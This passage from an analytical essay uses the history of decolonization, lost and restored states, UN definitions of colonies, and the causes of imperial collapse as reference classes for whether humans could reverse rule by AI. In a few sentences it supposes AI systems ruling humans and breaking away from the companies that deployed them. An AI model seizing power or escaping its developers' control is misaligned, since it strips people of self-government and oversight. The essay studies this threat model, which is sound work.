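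Her finding that half the states of 1816 are missing from today's map helps correct the zero in the tally above. Her list starts with those states and follows them forward, so it can include permanent losses. The missing half excludes states that disappeared and came back, as Austria did after Germany annexed it in 1938. Not all of the missing states were conquered by a much stronger power, since unification absorbed many small German and Italian states. Still, as a base rate for permanent loss of sovereignty, half is far higher than the 2% that the UN's population figures suggest.

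The difference comes largely from who is in the sample. The UN's 750 million people lived in territories that had mostly kept their own populations and stayed legally distinct from the metropole, which made it easy to turn them into states. A state that a neighbour had absorbed as a province had no separate administration, and after a few generations its population did not always want one. The UN figures suit a writer who thinks rule by AI would resemble a distant colonial administration, while Fazal's suit one who expects it to resemble absorption.

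### Clustering and the number of independent cases

The main objection to counting after decolonization is that the cases were not statistically independent. In 1960, 17 African states gained independence. The number of French colonies in the yearly data falls from 18 to 4 between 1960 and 1961, and the number of Portuguese colonies falls from 5 to none between 1975 and 1976. Colonies of the same empire shared a government in Europe, and a change in that government's policy could free all of them within months. Colonies of different empires were all affected by the war, the United Nations and the example of India. *Rethinking the End of Empire* centres its account on great powers and self-interested local elites, and a great power's preferences can affect many colonies at once.

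Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If *n* cases come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Eighty colonies in eight groups of ten carry about as much information as 15 independent cases if ρ, the correlation within groups, is 0.5, and as much as eight if ρ is 1. Nobody has measured ρ for decolonization, but the French and Portuguese figures suggest that it was high within empires.

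The conclusion depends heavily on how many independent cases there are. Suppose that all 80 colonies became free. For *n* independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the underlying chance of permanent subjugation, meaning the highest chance that would not make this result surprising, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It is about 4% for 80 cases, 18% for 15 and 31% for eight. If decolonization amounts to two observations, one wave in the Americas and another after 1945, the limit is 78%, and the same history rules out very little.

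Treating decolonization as one or two events probably goes too far. The empires of eight powers ended at different times and by different routes over thirty years, which provides more information than a single simultaneous shock would.

The objection also applies to the peak of colonial rule. INCOIS's *Colonial expansion 1876*, a table based on Alexander Supan's 1906 book on the growth of the European colonies, puts the colonized share of Africa's area at 10.8% in 1876 and 90.4% in 1900. Dozens of African societies lost their independence within one generation to a handful of competing governments with much the same weapons. If the reversals of 1960 count as only a few observations, so do the conquests of the 1880s, and a writer can't treat each conquest as separate evidence that strength leads to subjugation.

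The clustering bears most directly on the two quantities from the previous section, *c*, the chance that conditions for a reversal arise, and *r*, the chance of a reversal once they have. After 1945 the conditions arose for nearly every colony at roughly the same time, and most colonies became free. That is decent evidence that *r* was high, since dozens of movements and governments had to take the opportunity and nearly all did. But it is very little evidence about *c*, because the Second World War is only one observation, and Napoleon's invasion of Spain adds only one more. The First World War is harder to classify, because it exhausted several of the same colonial powers but the number of colonies hardly fell in the next two decades.

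## What independence restored and what it did not

Britain assembled the Gold Coast from the Fante states on the coast, the Asante kingdom in the forest behind them and a large territory further north. A researcher who enters the Gold Coast in a table, for 1939 or for today, treats it as if it were a single country that Britain had conquered. Asante fought several wars against Britain before being annexed in 1901. At independence in 1957, Asante became one of Ghana's regions.

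Most conquered territories therefore regained their sovereignty, but it is much less clear that most conquered peoples did. Choosing a later end date cannot settle the question, because it changes only when outcomes are measured, and researchers still have to decide which outcomes to measure.

### Ten conquered states

The table below gives some idea of how much this matters, using ten states that lost their independence between 1849 and 1912. A state counts as restored if it became independent again under its own name and ruling house, with roughly its old territory. It counts as absorbed into a successor state if its people became part of a new state that took over a colony at independence, and as absorbed into the conqueror if its land still belongs to the country that took it.

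| State | Loss of independence | Position afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | French and Spanish protectorates, 1912 | Independent in 1956 under its sultan | Restored |
| Cambodia | French protectorate, 1863 | Independent in 1953 under its king | Restored |
| Swaziland | Transvaal protectorate, 1894, then British rule | Independent in 1968 under its king | Restored |
| Asante | British annexation, 1901 | In Ghana since 1957 | Absorbed into a successor state |
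| Buganda | British protectorate, 1894 | In Uganda since 1962 | Absorbed into a successor state |
| Sokoto Caliphate | British conquest, 1903 | Mostly in Nigeria since 1960 | Absorbed into a successor state |
| Merina kingdom | French annexation, 1896 | In Madagascar, independent since 1960 | Absorbed into a successor state |
| Zulu kingdom | British annexation, 1887 | In South Africa since 1910 | Absorbed into a successor state |
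| Sikh empire | East India Company annexation, 1849 | Split between India and Pakistan in 1947 | Absorbed into successor states |
| Hawaii | American annexation, 1898 | An American state since 1959 | Absorbed into the conqueror |

Nine of the ten territories are no longer under the power that conquered them, but only three came back as states. With the same end date, the rate of reversal is therefore 90% if reversal means that the foreign ruler left, and 30% if it means that the conquered state returned.

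Some entries are debatable. The Merina kings claimed all of Madagascar and controlled perhaps two-thirds of it, and the republic of 1960 kept their capital, so one could call the republic a restoration and raise the figure from 30% to 40%. But France had abolished the monarchy, and the republic's first president, Philibert Tsiranana, was not Merina. Cambodia arguably regained more than it had lost, since its kings had paid tribute to both Siam and Vietnam before the French came. The Zulu entry again depends on the date chosen. South Africa governed itself from 1910, but its white rulers kept nearly all Black South Africans from voting in national elections until 1994.

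Ten cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. They are not random, because large and famous kingdoms had a better chance of returning than small chiefdoms did. The historian Martin Meredith writes in *The State of Africa* (2005) that the European powers merged some 10,000 African polities into about forty colonies and protectorates. Africa has 54 members of the United Nations today. If every one of them were a restored precolonial state, which is far from true, the share restored would still be only

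54 / 10,000 = 0.5%.

The figure of 10,000 is loose and must include many units too small for anyone to expect on a modern map. Still, the more finely a researcher divides the conquered societies, the lower the rate of restoration she will find, while the rate for territories stays the same.

Absorption into a successor state also had different effects in different places. Buganda's parliament declared the kingdom independent at the end of 1960, but Britain ignored the declaration. Buganda's king became Uganda's first president in 1963, a largely ceremonial post. Three years later the prime minister, Milton Obote, sent the army against the king's palace, and in 1967 he abolished Uganda's kingdoms. The government allowed them back in 1993, but only in a cultural role. Asante fared better, and an Asante politician, John Kufuor, won Ghana's presidency in 2000. Neither people regained its old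 state, but both could now compete for control of the state that had absorbed them, which they could not do under a British governor.

How to count these cases depends on what a writer on AI wants to know. If the question is whether humans as a species would ever escape AI rule, the writer can reasonably count Buganda as a reversal, because people from the colonized population replaced the foreign rulers. A writer asking whether a particular nation or way of governing would survive should count it as a loss. By that standard, the historical record is much less encouraging.

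### Why the colonial borders stayed

In 1958 the All African People's Conference in Accra, a gathering of parties and movements from across the continent, publicly rejected the frontiers that the colonial powers had drawn. By July 1964 most African heads of state preferred to keep them. In *Border Disputes Among African States* (1964), a resolution from the Organisation of African Unity's summit in Cairo, they called the borders that existed on the day of independence "a tangible reality" and pledged to respect them.

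The pledge followed alarm over clashes between Ethiopia and Somalia along their frontier early that year, which the organisation's ministers had discussed in Dar es Salaam in February. Somalia wanted to unite all the lands where Somalis lived, including parts of Ethiopia and Kenya. If a shared language or ancestry could justify moving one border, it could justify moving nearly all of them, and few of the new governments were sure of winning the wars that might follow. Somalia rejected the resolution, as did Morocco, which had fought Algeria the previous autumn over land it claimed to have held before French rule.

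The leaders in Cairo were as reluctant to merge their states as to divide them. According to the Organization of African Unity's *Resolutions Adopted by the First Ordinary Session of the Assembly* (1964), they sent Ghana's proposal for a single government of Africa to specialized commissions for study. They also sought a United Nations guarantee for the territory of Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland, three British possessions that South Africa might have tried to annex. The border rule that prevented a sovereign Asante therefore helped protect Swaziland, a surviving kingdom that happened to lie within its own colonial borders.

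Newly independent governments in Asia defended their borders just as firmly. Cooper (2025), in *Decolonizing Decolonization*, describes the Naga of north-eastern India, whose leader Angami Zapu Phizo argued that they deserved sovereignty as much as India did. India refused them both independence and autonomy within a federation. Phizo's movement then appealed abroad, but newly independent states received it coldly, and the UN had an interest in keeping its new members intact. India also rejected the claims of Hyderabad, a large princely state that had kept some self-government under the British.

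Secession rarely worked in Africa either. In the 1960s, Katanga tried to leave the Congo and Biafra tried to leave Nigeria, and both failed. Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993 and South Sudan left Sudan in 2011. Eritrea had been a separate Italian colony, so its independence restored a colonial border and was less of an exception than it looks.

The case for keeping colonial borders is that it probably prevented a number of wars between African states. The harm fell mainly on groups such as the Naga, who were too few to control the government they had been handed to. A count of territories reflects the benefit but not this harm, because it lists India and Nigeria each as one sovereign country.

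### What the United Nations counted as a colony

The tally by date takes its low figure for colonial rule today from the UN list of territories, which follows a legal definition from the end of 1960. On 14 December of that year, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on the granting of independence to colonial countries and peoples*, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including those of Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. Its preamble appeals to the "self-determination of all peoples", but the declaration also condemns any attempt to disrupt a country's territorial integrity. Both a people that wanted to leave an existing state and the state itself could therefore cite the declaration in their support.

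The next day the Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members in determining whether or not an obligation* (1960) exists to report on a territory. Under the UN Charter, a country that governed a non-self-governing territory had to send the UN regular information about conditions there. The principles set out how to recognize such a territory:

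1. It is geographically separate from the country that administers it, and its people are ethnically or culturally distinct.
2. If so, other facts about its administration, law, economy or history may count as well. They strengthen the case if they place the territory arbitrarily in a subordinate position.

The principles also set conditions for a territory that ended its colonial status by joining an independent state. Its people needed free institutions and equal rights with the citizens of the other country, and they had to approve the union in a vote by universal adult suffrage. A companion resolution, 1542, applied the definition to Portugal, which claimed that its colonies were overseas provinces and had sent no information about them. The Assembly listed nine of these territories, including Angola, Mozambique, Timor and Goa.

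Hawaii shows how much depended on these conditions. Its voters chose statehood in 1959, the year before the UN General Assembly set them out, but the ballot offered only statehood or continued status as an American territory. Native Hawaiians were by then a minority of the electorate. Goa held no vote before India took it from Portugal by force in 1961.

Through the 1950s, Belgian diplomats argued for a much wider definition, under which the Charter's duties covered every people that did not govern itself, including indigenous peoples inside independent states. This position became known as the Belgian thesis, and Pearson (2017) traces the diplomacy behind it in *Defending Empire at the United Nations*. Joseph Nisot, speaking for Belgium in 1953, said the narrow reading had deprived many peoples of a protection they had enjoyed under the League of Nations, whose members had promised just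 treatment to native inhabitants of any territory they controlled. British officials made a similar complaint about what they called the "Salt Water Fallacy", the idea that ruling other peoples was wrong only if a country had crossed a sea to reach them.

Belgium still ruled the Congo, and Pearson has no doubt that it also wanted to shield abuses there from criticism. It collected information on poor social conditions in independent countries in Asia and Latin America so that its own colonies would compare well. Pearson nevertheless thinks the point about indigenous peoples was important, and it is hard to disagree. Although Belgium's motive was bad, there was no very good reason to treat peoples ruled from overseas differently from indigenous peoples ruled within a state's own borders. The practical reason was that the United States, the Soviet Union, India and the Latin American republics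 all had indigenous peoples within their borders, and few governments will vote to put themselves under supervision.

During the debate on Resolution 1514, a British delegate raised the same inconsistency against the Soviet Union, which had proposed its own, harsher declaration against colonialism. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1960, he said that some 500 million people had become independent of Britain since 1939, and contrasted them with the 22 million inhabitants of six countries that had suffered wholly or partly in the same period.

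The narrow definition left out many people. *The UN Year of Indigenous Peoples 1993* quotes an estimate of some 300 million indigenous people in 70 countries, roughly 150 times the population of the territories on the UN list today. They are not all victims of conquest by a foreign state, and most have never asked for a country of their own. Independence often did little for their claims. They mostly owned land collectively, under customary law, and Gilbert (2003) notes in *The Treatment of Territory of Indigenous Peoples* that neither the colonial powers nor the independent states that followed recognized this law. International law now gives indigenous peoples a right of internal self-determination, which they exercise within an existing state, as Mensi explains.

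### Tibet and West Papua

Tibet had governed itself in practice since 1913, though almost no state recognized it as independent. Chinese troops entered in 1950, and the Tibetan government accepted Chinese sovereignty the next year in an agreement that the Dalai Lama repudiated after he fled to India in 1959. China maintains that Tibet has belonged to it since the thirteenth century and therefore was not conquered. Because Tibet borders the rest of China by land, it was never put on the UN list of non-self-governing territories. The General Assembly called in 1961 for respect for Tibetans' right to self-determination, but it had no committee responsible for following up.

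West Papua, the western half of New Guinea, met the geographical test but did not become independent. The Netherlands kept it when the rest of the Dutch East Indies became Indonesia, and was preparing it for independence. Indonesia claimed it as part of the same former colony, an argument close to the rule African leaders adopted in Cairo. Under a 1962 agreement, the Netherlands handed the territory to the UN, which passed it to Indonesia the following year on condition that the inhabitants would later choose their future. In 1969 Indonesian officials selected about a thousand of some 800,000 Papuans to vote, and they voted unanimously to stay. The vote did not use universal suffrage, which Resolution 1541 required for any such union. The General Assembly took note of the result and dropped the question from its agenda.

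Each place has more inhabitants today than all 17 territories on the UN list combined. The contrast with East Timor suggests that being on the list had some value. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, but the UN continued to treat it as a Portuguese territory awaiting self-determination. Its people voted for independence in a UN referendum in 1999 and gained it in 2002. The legal status preserved East Timor's claim to self-determination, but Indonesia agreed to the vote only after an economic crisis had brought down its president.

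### Settler colonies

In the Americas and Australia, independence went to the settlers and did not reverse the conquest. The United States counts as a former colony in any list of territories, yet the Cherokee and the Lakota lost most of their land to the independent republic. Cooper describes a school of Latin American scholars who argue that the effects of colonialism still exclude indigenous people from political life two centuries after independence. He thinks they pass too quickly over what workers and peasants won in between, but he does not dispute the exclusion. Where settlers stayed a minority, as in Algeria and Rhodesia, they eventually lost power. Some peoples did not survive until independence. The Beothuk of Newfoundland had disappeared as a people by about 1829, so no choice of end date can show them recovering. If advanced AI is compared to settlers, the parallel to the settlers'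 independence in 1776 would be AI systems breaking away from the company or government that had deployed them, which would do nothing for the humans already under their control.

### How much formal sovereignty was worth

Kwame Nkrumah, by then president of Ghana, argued in *Neo-Colonialism: The Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965) that a state could recover its legal independence and still be controlled from abroad. He described a state with all the outward signs of sovereignty whose economy, and through it its politics, is directed by outsiders. Foreign companies, lenders and aid donors could do this without answering for the people affected, whereas a colonial government at least had to answer for them at home.

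He had plenty of evidence. Most of France's former colonies in West and Central Africa kept a currency that the French treasury guaranteed, in return for holding much of their foreign reserves in Paris. French troops restored the president of Gabon after a coup in 1964. Algeria won its independence in a war, but Cooper notes that the 1962 treaty let France carry out atomic tests there and keep military bases for a time.

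In *Quasi-States* (1990), the political scientist Robert Jackson distinguished negative sovereignty, a legal right to freedom from outside interference, from positive sovereignty, a government's actual ability to rule its territory and provide for its people. In his account, European states had generally needed some of that ability before others granted them the right. After 1945 colonies received the right first, and Resolution 1514 explicitly ruled out lack of preparation as a reason for delay. Many of the new states could not have defended themselves, and some could not control their own countryside. They survived because other governments respected their borders.

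Nkrumah thought powerful outsiders were undermining the new states, and Jackson thought international rules were propping them up. Both can be true of the same country. The Congo under Mobutu Sese Seko kept its UN seat and its colonial borders while, as Cooper writes, he enriched himself and Western companies with the help of the United States, France and Belgium. If Jackson is even partly right, today's borders reflect the restraint of strong states more than the strength of formerly conquered peoples.

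In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that nationalist leaders such as Nkrumah, Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica saw empire as a hierarchy that ran through the whole international order, and tried to rebuild that order. She disputes the idea that they settled for a flag and a seat at the UN, and her account implies that even the people who won independence judged it insufficient. They made self-determination a legal right at the UN. They proposed regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean, so that small states would depend less on their former rulers. In the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order, with better terms of trade for poor countries and more control over foreign companies. The Caribbean federation collapsed in 1962 after four years, and the economic programme faded because of opposition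 from rich countries and the debt crisis of the 1980s.

Cooper describes a different loss, the chance for Africans to claim schools and wages as French citizens. They would have had that claim under the plan of Léopold Sédar Senghor, later the first president of Senegal, who wanted the French African territories to form a federation that would join France as an equal. Instead Senegal became sovereign, and its government had to ask France for aid. Each country's leaders were now responsible for its people, whatever colonial rule had done to the economy they inherited.

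Despite these serious limits, legal independence gave governments powers that colonial subjects had lacked. In September 1939 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, declared India at war with Germany without consulting its elected politicians. After 1947 no foreigner could do that, and India stayed out of both Cold War alliances. Ghana kept a British general at the head of its armed forces for four years after independence, until Nkrumah dismissed him in 1961. In 1939 no African politician in the Gold Coast could have dismissed any British officer. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in 1956, and Algeria took majority control of French oil operations on its soil in 1971.

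Ordinary people also gained from independence. In the 1960s and into the 1970s, Cooper writes, the new governments spent more on health and education, and in much of Africa literacy and life expectancy rose while infant mortality fell. Governments could also play rival patrons against each other during the Cold War. When the recession of the 1970s left many of them in debt, the International Monetary Fund made cuts in social spending a condition of its loans. This was a real loss of control, but governments could bargain over the terms, which few colonies had been able to do.

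Cooper argues that people who use the term neo-colonialism assume an answer before clearly asking what changed and what did not. He would rather follow what happened to institutions over time than look for a colonial "legacy" that explains everything. African elites have now held power for about as long as colonial rule lasted in much of the continent, and they caused some of what went wrong. South Korea, a Japanese colony until 1945, is now rich. Yet by the estimate he cites, global inequality is about as great as it was in the early twentieth century, at the height of Western imperialism. Control over laws, public office and armies has reversed almost completely since 1939, but the distribution of the world's income has changed much less.

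### The return of empire

Independence can also fail to last. Cooper calls attempts to rebuild empire "reimperialization." His main example is Russia, which took over two provinces of Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He contrasts most colonial powers, which aimed to exploit their subjects, with Russia, whose declared goal is to eliminate Ukraine as a state and Ukrainians as a distinct people. He also counts President Trump's proposals to proclaim American sovereignty over Gaza, Greenland, the Panama Canal and Canada as reimperialization, whatever comes of them, because they disregard the wishes of the people who live there.

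The simple model in the previous section, with its yearly chance *h* of becoming free, assumed that a colony, once free, stays free. Suppose instead that each free territory has a chance *f* of losing its independence in a given year. If both rates hold for long enough, the share of territories under foreign rule settles at

*f* / (*f* + *h*).

If colonies gain independence at a rate *h* of 1.8% a year, the rate that matched the result for 1975, and independent territories lose it at a rate *f* of 0.1%, about 5% of territories are under foreign rule at any time. If *h* falls to 0.3%, the average yearly fall in the number of colonies between the wars, the same *f* leaves 25% under foreign rule. Today's count of zero colonies therefore depends on *f* staying very low. Fazal credits the norm against conquest for this, and Cooper sees both Russia's war and the American proposals as threats to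 that norm.

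## Why colonial rule ended

Colonies gained independence far faster in the 1960s than between the world wars. Most historians explain the change by combining several of six causes: the loss of local partners, mass nationalism, world war, pressure from other powers, new beliefs about legitimate rule, and politics in the metropole (the ruling country). *A Comparative Study of French and British Decolonization*, for example, holds that postwar hardship, two superpowers opposed to empire, and stronger nationalist elites together forced France and Britain to withdraw.

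The causes still need to be separated because each depended on a different feature of the rulers, their subjects or the rest of the world. Darwin points out in *The Late Colonial State Revisited* (2025) that historians now use "decolonization" for a much broader shift in relations between colonies and their former masters. The six explanations mostly address only the departure of a foreign government.

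### Local partners

Colonial governments were small. In the late 1930s fewer than 400 British administrators governed some 20 million people in Nigeria. The Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that ran a country of nearly 400 million, had about 1,200 officers in the early 1940s, and roughly half of them were Indian.

In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the historian Ronald Robinson argued that Europeans could rule cheaply because local people did most of the ruling. Chiefs collected taxes and settled disputes, clerks kept the records, and local soldiers put down revolts. In return they received offices, protection, trade or an advantage over their rivals. In his theory, a colonial government lasted as long as it could find enough partners and keep them from uniting against it. Once too many of them joined the nationalists, it had to leave or rule by force,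 which it could not afford.

The Gold Coast fits this explanation well. In February 1948 police in Accra fired on a march of ex-servicemen, and riots followed. British officials concluded that the chiefs they had governed through no longer had enough influence. In 1950 they imprisoned Nkrumah for his part in a campaign of strikes. His party won 34 of the 38 directly contested seats in the election of February 1951. The governor, Charles Arden-Clarke, needed a partner with a popular following and nobody else had one, so he released Nkrumah and asked him to lead the government.

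But colonial governments had always depended on local partners, so that dependence cannot explain why they fell when they did. In 1857 most of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied, and Britain reconquered northern India with the help of Sikhs and other Indian troops who had stayed loyal. The theory is also hard to test, because one can always infer from a colony's independence that its rulers had run out of partners, and sometimes that inference is wrong. Gabon's leaders asked in 1958 to become a French department, and France refused. When Britain announced in January 1968 that it would withdraw its forces from the Gulf, the ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to pay for them to stay.

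### Mass nationalism

Strikes, boycotts and revolts made colonies more expensive to hold. By the late 1950s, France had more than 400,000 troops in Algeria, nearly one for every two European settlers.

Foreign rule did not automatically produce independence movements. In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* (2013), the political scientist Adria Lawrence found that leaders in the French empire mostly began by asking for equal rights within it and turned to independence where France refused. Mass protest then broke out when events such as the defeat of 1940 or the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942 had disrupted French authority. In Algeria, settlers blocked even modest reforms, which led to war. In Martinique, which became a French department in 1946, most politicians kept working within the French state.

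Statistical work on a longer period also suggests that nationalists needed a favorable shift in power. Wimmer and Feinstein, in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, followed 145 of today's states from 1816 until each became a nation-state. The change was more likely when such a shift let nationalists overthrow or absorb the existing regime. They found no evidence that industrialization made a difference, although it is central to many theories of nationalism.

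Popular resistance explains the end of colonial rule in Algeria much better than in the territories around it. Guinea was the only French territory in Africa to vote for immediate independence in the referendum of September 1958. By the end of 1960, every other French territory in West and Central Africa was independent, mostly without a revolt. More generally, according to a passage reproduced by International School History, large-scale revolt was not the norm.

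Where people did revolt, the colonial army often won. Britain had defeated the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya by the end of 1956 but still left in 1963. The rebellion probably contributed to the decision to leave, since few British ministers wanted to fight another one.

### War and the Japanese conquests

By May 1942 Japan had driven Britain, the Netherlands and the United States out of nearly all of South East Asia. At Singapore in February, some 85,000 British, Indian and Australian troops surrendered to a smaller Japanese force. The surrender destroyed the Europeans' reputation for invincibility, but the practical damage to colonial rule was probably more serious. Japan interned the officials who ran each colony and gave many of their posts to local people. It trained local armies, and in 1943 it declared Burma and the Philippines independent while keeping real control of both. The returning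 powers therefore faced people with weapons and some experience of government.

The war also cost the colonial powers a great deal of money. By 1945 Britain owed other countries more than £3 billion, over a third of it to India, and in 1946 it borrowed $3.75 billion from the United States.

The order in which colonies became independent partly supports this explanation. Burma, Indonesia and the Philippines were independent by the end of 1949, before any British colony in Africa. Spain and Portugal, which stayed out of the war, were among the last to give up their colonies. But Malaya, which Japan had occupied for more than three years, did not become independent until 1957, the same year as Ghana.

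Economic exhaustion is a weaker explanation than it looks. The First World War also drained Britain and France, but few of their colonies became independent after it. By 1960, when France gave up most of its colonies, output per person in both countries was well above its prewar level. If their governments had left because they were too poor to stay, they should have left sooner or changed their minds once they were rich again.

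### Pressure from outside powers

The United States had influence over its allies because they needed its money and protection. This influence was clearest during the Suez Crisis. Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France. British and French troops landed a week later, supposedly to separate the two sides.

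Britain's weak point was its currency. It had promised to hold the pound at $2.80, so the Bank of England had to buy pounds with dollars whenever others sold. The Bank lost $279 million of its reserves in November alone. Britain could have borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, but the American government would not support a loan until British troops were leaving. The cabinet accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced a withdrawal on 3 December, and the loan followed within days.

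Egypt was already sovereign before the Suez crisis, so the crisis shows how outsiders could stop a stronger state from reasserting control, not how a colony became free. Its effect on decolonization elsewhere is uncertain. Britain had planned independence for Ghana and Malaya before the crisis, and France fought on in Algeria for another five years.

The Soviet Union supported independence at the United Nations and armed movements in Portugal's African colonies. Its influence on Washington may have mattered more, because officials there feared that nationalists would turn to Moscow if the West refused their demands. The same fear could also lead the United States to support colonial rule, as in Vietnam, where communists led the independence movement and the United States was paying most of the cost of France's war by 1954. Washington also muted its criticism of Portugal because it wanted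 to keep an air base in the Azores.

Outside pressure worked only when the ruler depended on the countries applying it. In November 1956, the United States condemned both the British landings at Suez and the Soviet Union's suppression of an uprising in Hungary. Unlike Britain, the Soviet Union did not need American loans, and Hungary stayed under Soviet domination for another 33 years.

### Changed beliefs about legitimate rule

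In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), the political scientist Neta Crawford argued that colonial rule ended partly because its defenders lost a long argument about whether it was right. Campaigners first turned opinion against slavery, then against forced labour, which an international convention restricted in 1930. Each reform implied that colonized people had interests their rulers must respect. The League of Nations mandates then made some colonial governments answer, at least on paper, to an outside body. Eventually most governments would accept only the defence that colonial rule prepared people to govern themselves, which implied that it would have to end.

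Some metropoles were more exposed to the argument than others. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* traces the difference to the source of political authority. A king could rule Castilians and Peruvians alike as his subjects without deciding whether they were one people. A government that draws its authority from the people has to decide who belongs to them. Either the colonized belong and should vote, or they are a separate people with a claim to their own state. Britain, France and the United States also set up colonial legislatures, where local politicians could make this case. On this account, the tension between popular sovereignty and colonial rule ended those three empires, while outside pressure ended the dynastic empires of Spain and Portugal.

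Jansen and Osterhammel define decolonization partly by a change of belief, the lasting loss of legitimacy for rule by people whom the population regards as alien. This loss affected what governments would say in public, since even the colonial powers that disliked the General Assembly's 1960 declaration abstained rather than vote against it.

It is hard to tell how much of the stated support for self-determination was sincere. In August 1941 Churchill and Roosevelt promised in the Atlantic Charter to respect the right of all peoples to choose their government, but a few weeks later Churchill told Parliament that he had meant the countries under Nazi rule. The UN General Assembly's 1960 vote for ending colonial rule was also partly an effect of decolonization, since many of the votes came from states that had just become independent.

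A belief shared across the world also cannot explain why Ghana became free in 1957 and Angola in 1975, because it is the same for every colony in a given year. Wimmer and Feinstein found that the worldwide spread of the nation-state model poorly predicted when a particular country would adopt it. Much depended on whether the colonial power cared about international opinion. British ministers did not think they could openly defy a large majority at the United Nations, but Portugal defied one for fourteen years.

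### Politics in the metropole

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt argues in *Ending Empire* (2005) that metropoles were more likely to fight than to leave quickly when more people at home could block a withdrawal. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament could usually concede independence and stay in office. White settlers in Kenya elected nobody to Westminster, whereas settlers in Algeria sent deputies to Paris, where short-lived coalitions could fall if they lost a few votes. A revolt by settlers and army officers brought down the Fourth Republic in 1958. Charles de Gaulle then governed under a constitution that gave the president much more freedom from parliament, but withdrawing from Algeria still took him nearly four years, a referendum and the defeat of an army putsch.

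The cost of treating colonized people equally also affected politics at home. Strang (2012), in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, a chapter first printed in 1994, uses T. H. Marshall's division of citizenship into legal, political and social rights. As Europeans gained votes and welfare benefits, the gap between them and colonial subjects widened. The colonial powers were unwilling to close it by granting full citizenship rights, and they found it distasteful to crush movements modelled on those in Europe. France came closest to closing the gap. It made its colonial subjects citizens in 1946, and African trade unions then demanded the family allowances that French workers received. In 1956 France handed control of local budgets to elected African governments, which would have to meet such claims themselves. Cooper's work on African labour treats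 the cost of equality as a large part of the reason for this transfer.

Szostak, in *Unprecedented Development*, credits democracy for the peaceful independence of many colonies, because voters who doubted the value of empire could change policy. *Letting Go without a Fight*, a statistical study of 1900–94, also finds that democracies were less likely to go to war with their colonies, but attributes this mainly to institutional limits on the executive rather than to mass politics. Those limits resemble the blocking powers that Spruyt blames for delaying decolonization. Both findings could be right, since a leader who needs many people's consent may find it hard both to start a war and to give up territory. France, which fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria, is a difficult case for any claim that democracies decolonized peacefully.

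Portugal's dictatorship resisted decolonization longest. By the early 1970s Portugal was fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, and in some years the armed forces took around 40% of state spending. Voters could not remove the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano. In 1973 he angered career officers with a decree that let former conscripts overtake them in seniority, and their complaint about promotions turned into opposition to the wars. On 25 April 1974 a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the regime in a day. In July the new government recognized the colonies' right to independence, and by November 1975 all five of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

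The coup that determined when Portugal left its colonies began in Portugal itself, though the wars abroad had made the officers willing to attempt it. But domestic politics can explain the delays and the wars much better than it can explain why democracies and dictatorships, coalitions and single-party cabinets, all ended colonial rule within about thirty years.

### The effect of earlier independence elsewhere

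If every metropole moved in the same direction, something common to them probably pushed them. Age made almost no difference to a colony's chance of independence, and Strang looked instead at conditions outside the colony. He found three that help to explain the changing rate:

- the presence of a hegemonic power, meaning one state that dominates the world economy
- the rise of an anticolonial political discourse
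- diffusion, in which independence in one place makes it more likely in others

The first explanation assumes that a dominant economy gains from open markets, and that rival empires close markets off. Britain was dominant in the middle of the nineteenth century, when there were few overseas colonies, and the United States was dominant after 1945. Two periods are not much evidence, and Britain was conquering India during part of its period of dominance.

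Strang tested diffusion among British and French colonies with two models. In an epidemic model, the rate at which colonies become independent depends on *N*, the number of related colonies already free. A simple form is

rate = exp(*a* + *bN*),

where a positive *b* means that each independence raises the rate for the rest by the same proportion. In a salience model the rate depends on the time since the last independence, so that an example matters most while it is fresh. He found that diffusion ran within regions. It did not run through each empire as a whole, or across the world.

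On this view, Ghana's independence should have mattered more in neighbouring Togo, a French territory, than in British Guiana. Other results are less clear-cut. Strang's longer study, which goes back to 1500, found diffusion both within and across empires, and Wimmer and Feinstein found it within empires and among neighbours. The disagreement may come partly from Spanish America, where colonies of the same empire were also neighbours.

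Yearly counts of colonies allow a rough estimate of how strong diffusion would have to be. The annual rate of decline in the number of colonies increased about eightyfold, from 0.3% between the wars to 24% in 1960–61. The count dropped by 19 between 1939 and 1960. If those 19 departures alone caused the increase, each must have raised the rate by about 26%, since 1.26 to the nineteenth power is about 80. That seems too large an effect for any single departure, except perhaps India's. If diffusion worked this way, the rate should also have kept climbing after 1961, when still more colonies were free. Instead it fell to an average of 6.6%, presumably because most of the easier cases had gone. Diffusion was probably real but not sufficient to explain the increase. Some of what looks like diffusion may be the effect of pressures that neighbouring colonies often faced at the same time.

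### India, 1942 to 1947

Japanese troops took Rangoon, the capital of Burma, in March 1942. Within weeks the British government sent a minister, Stafford Cripps, to offer India self-government after the war, with a right for provinces to stay out. Japan's advance and pressure from Roosevelt, two of the six causes, lay behind the offer. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, rejected it because it gave Indians too little immediate power.

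In August 1942 Congress demanded that Britain quit India. The government arrested Gandhi and the other leaders within hours, and crowds cut railway and telegraph lines and attacked police stations. Britain used more than fifty battalions and regained control in about two months. It succeeded because its Indian soldiers, policemen and officials mostly stayed loyal. The Indian army kept growing, reaching about 2.5 million volunteers by 1945. At this stage mass nationalism had made India harder to govern but could not end British rule while most Indians in British service stayed loyal.

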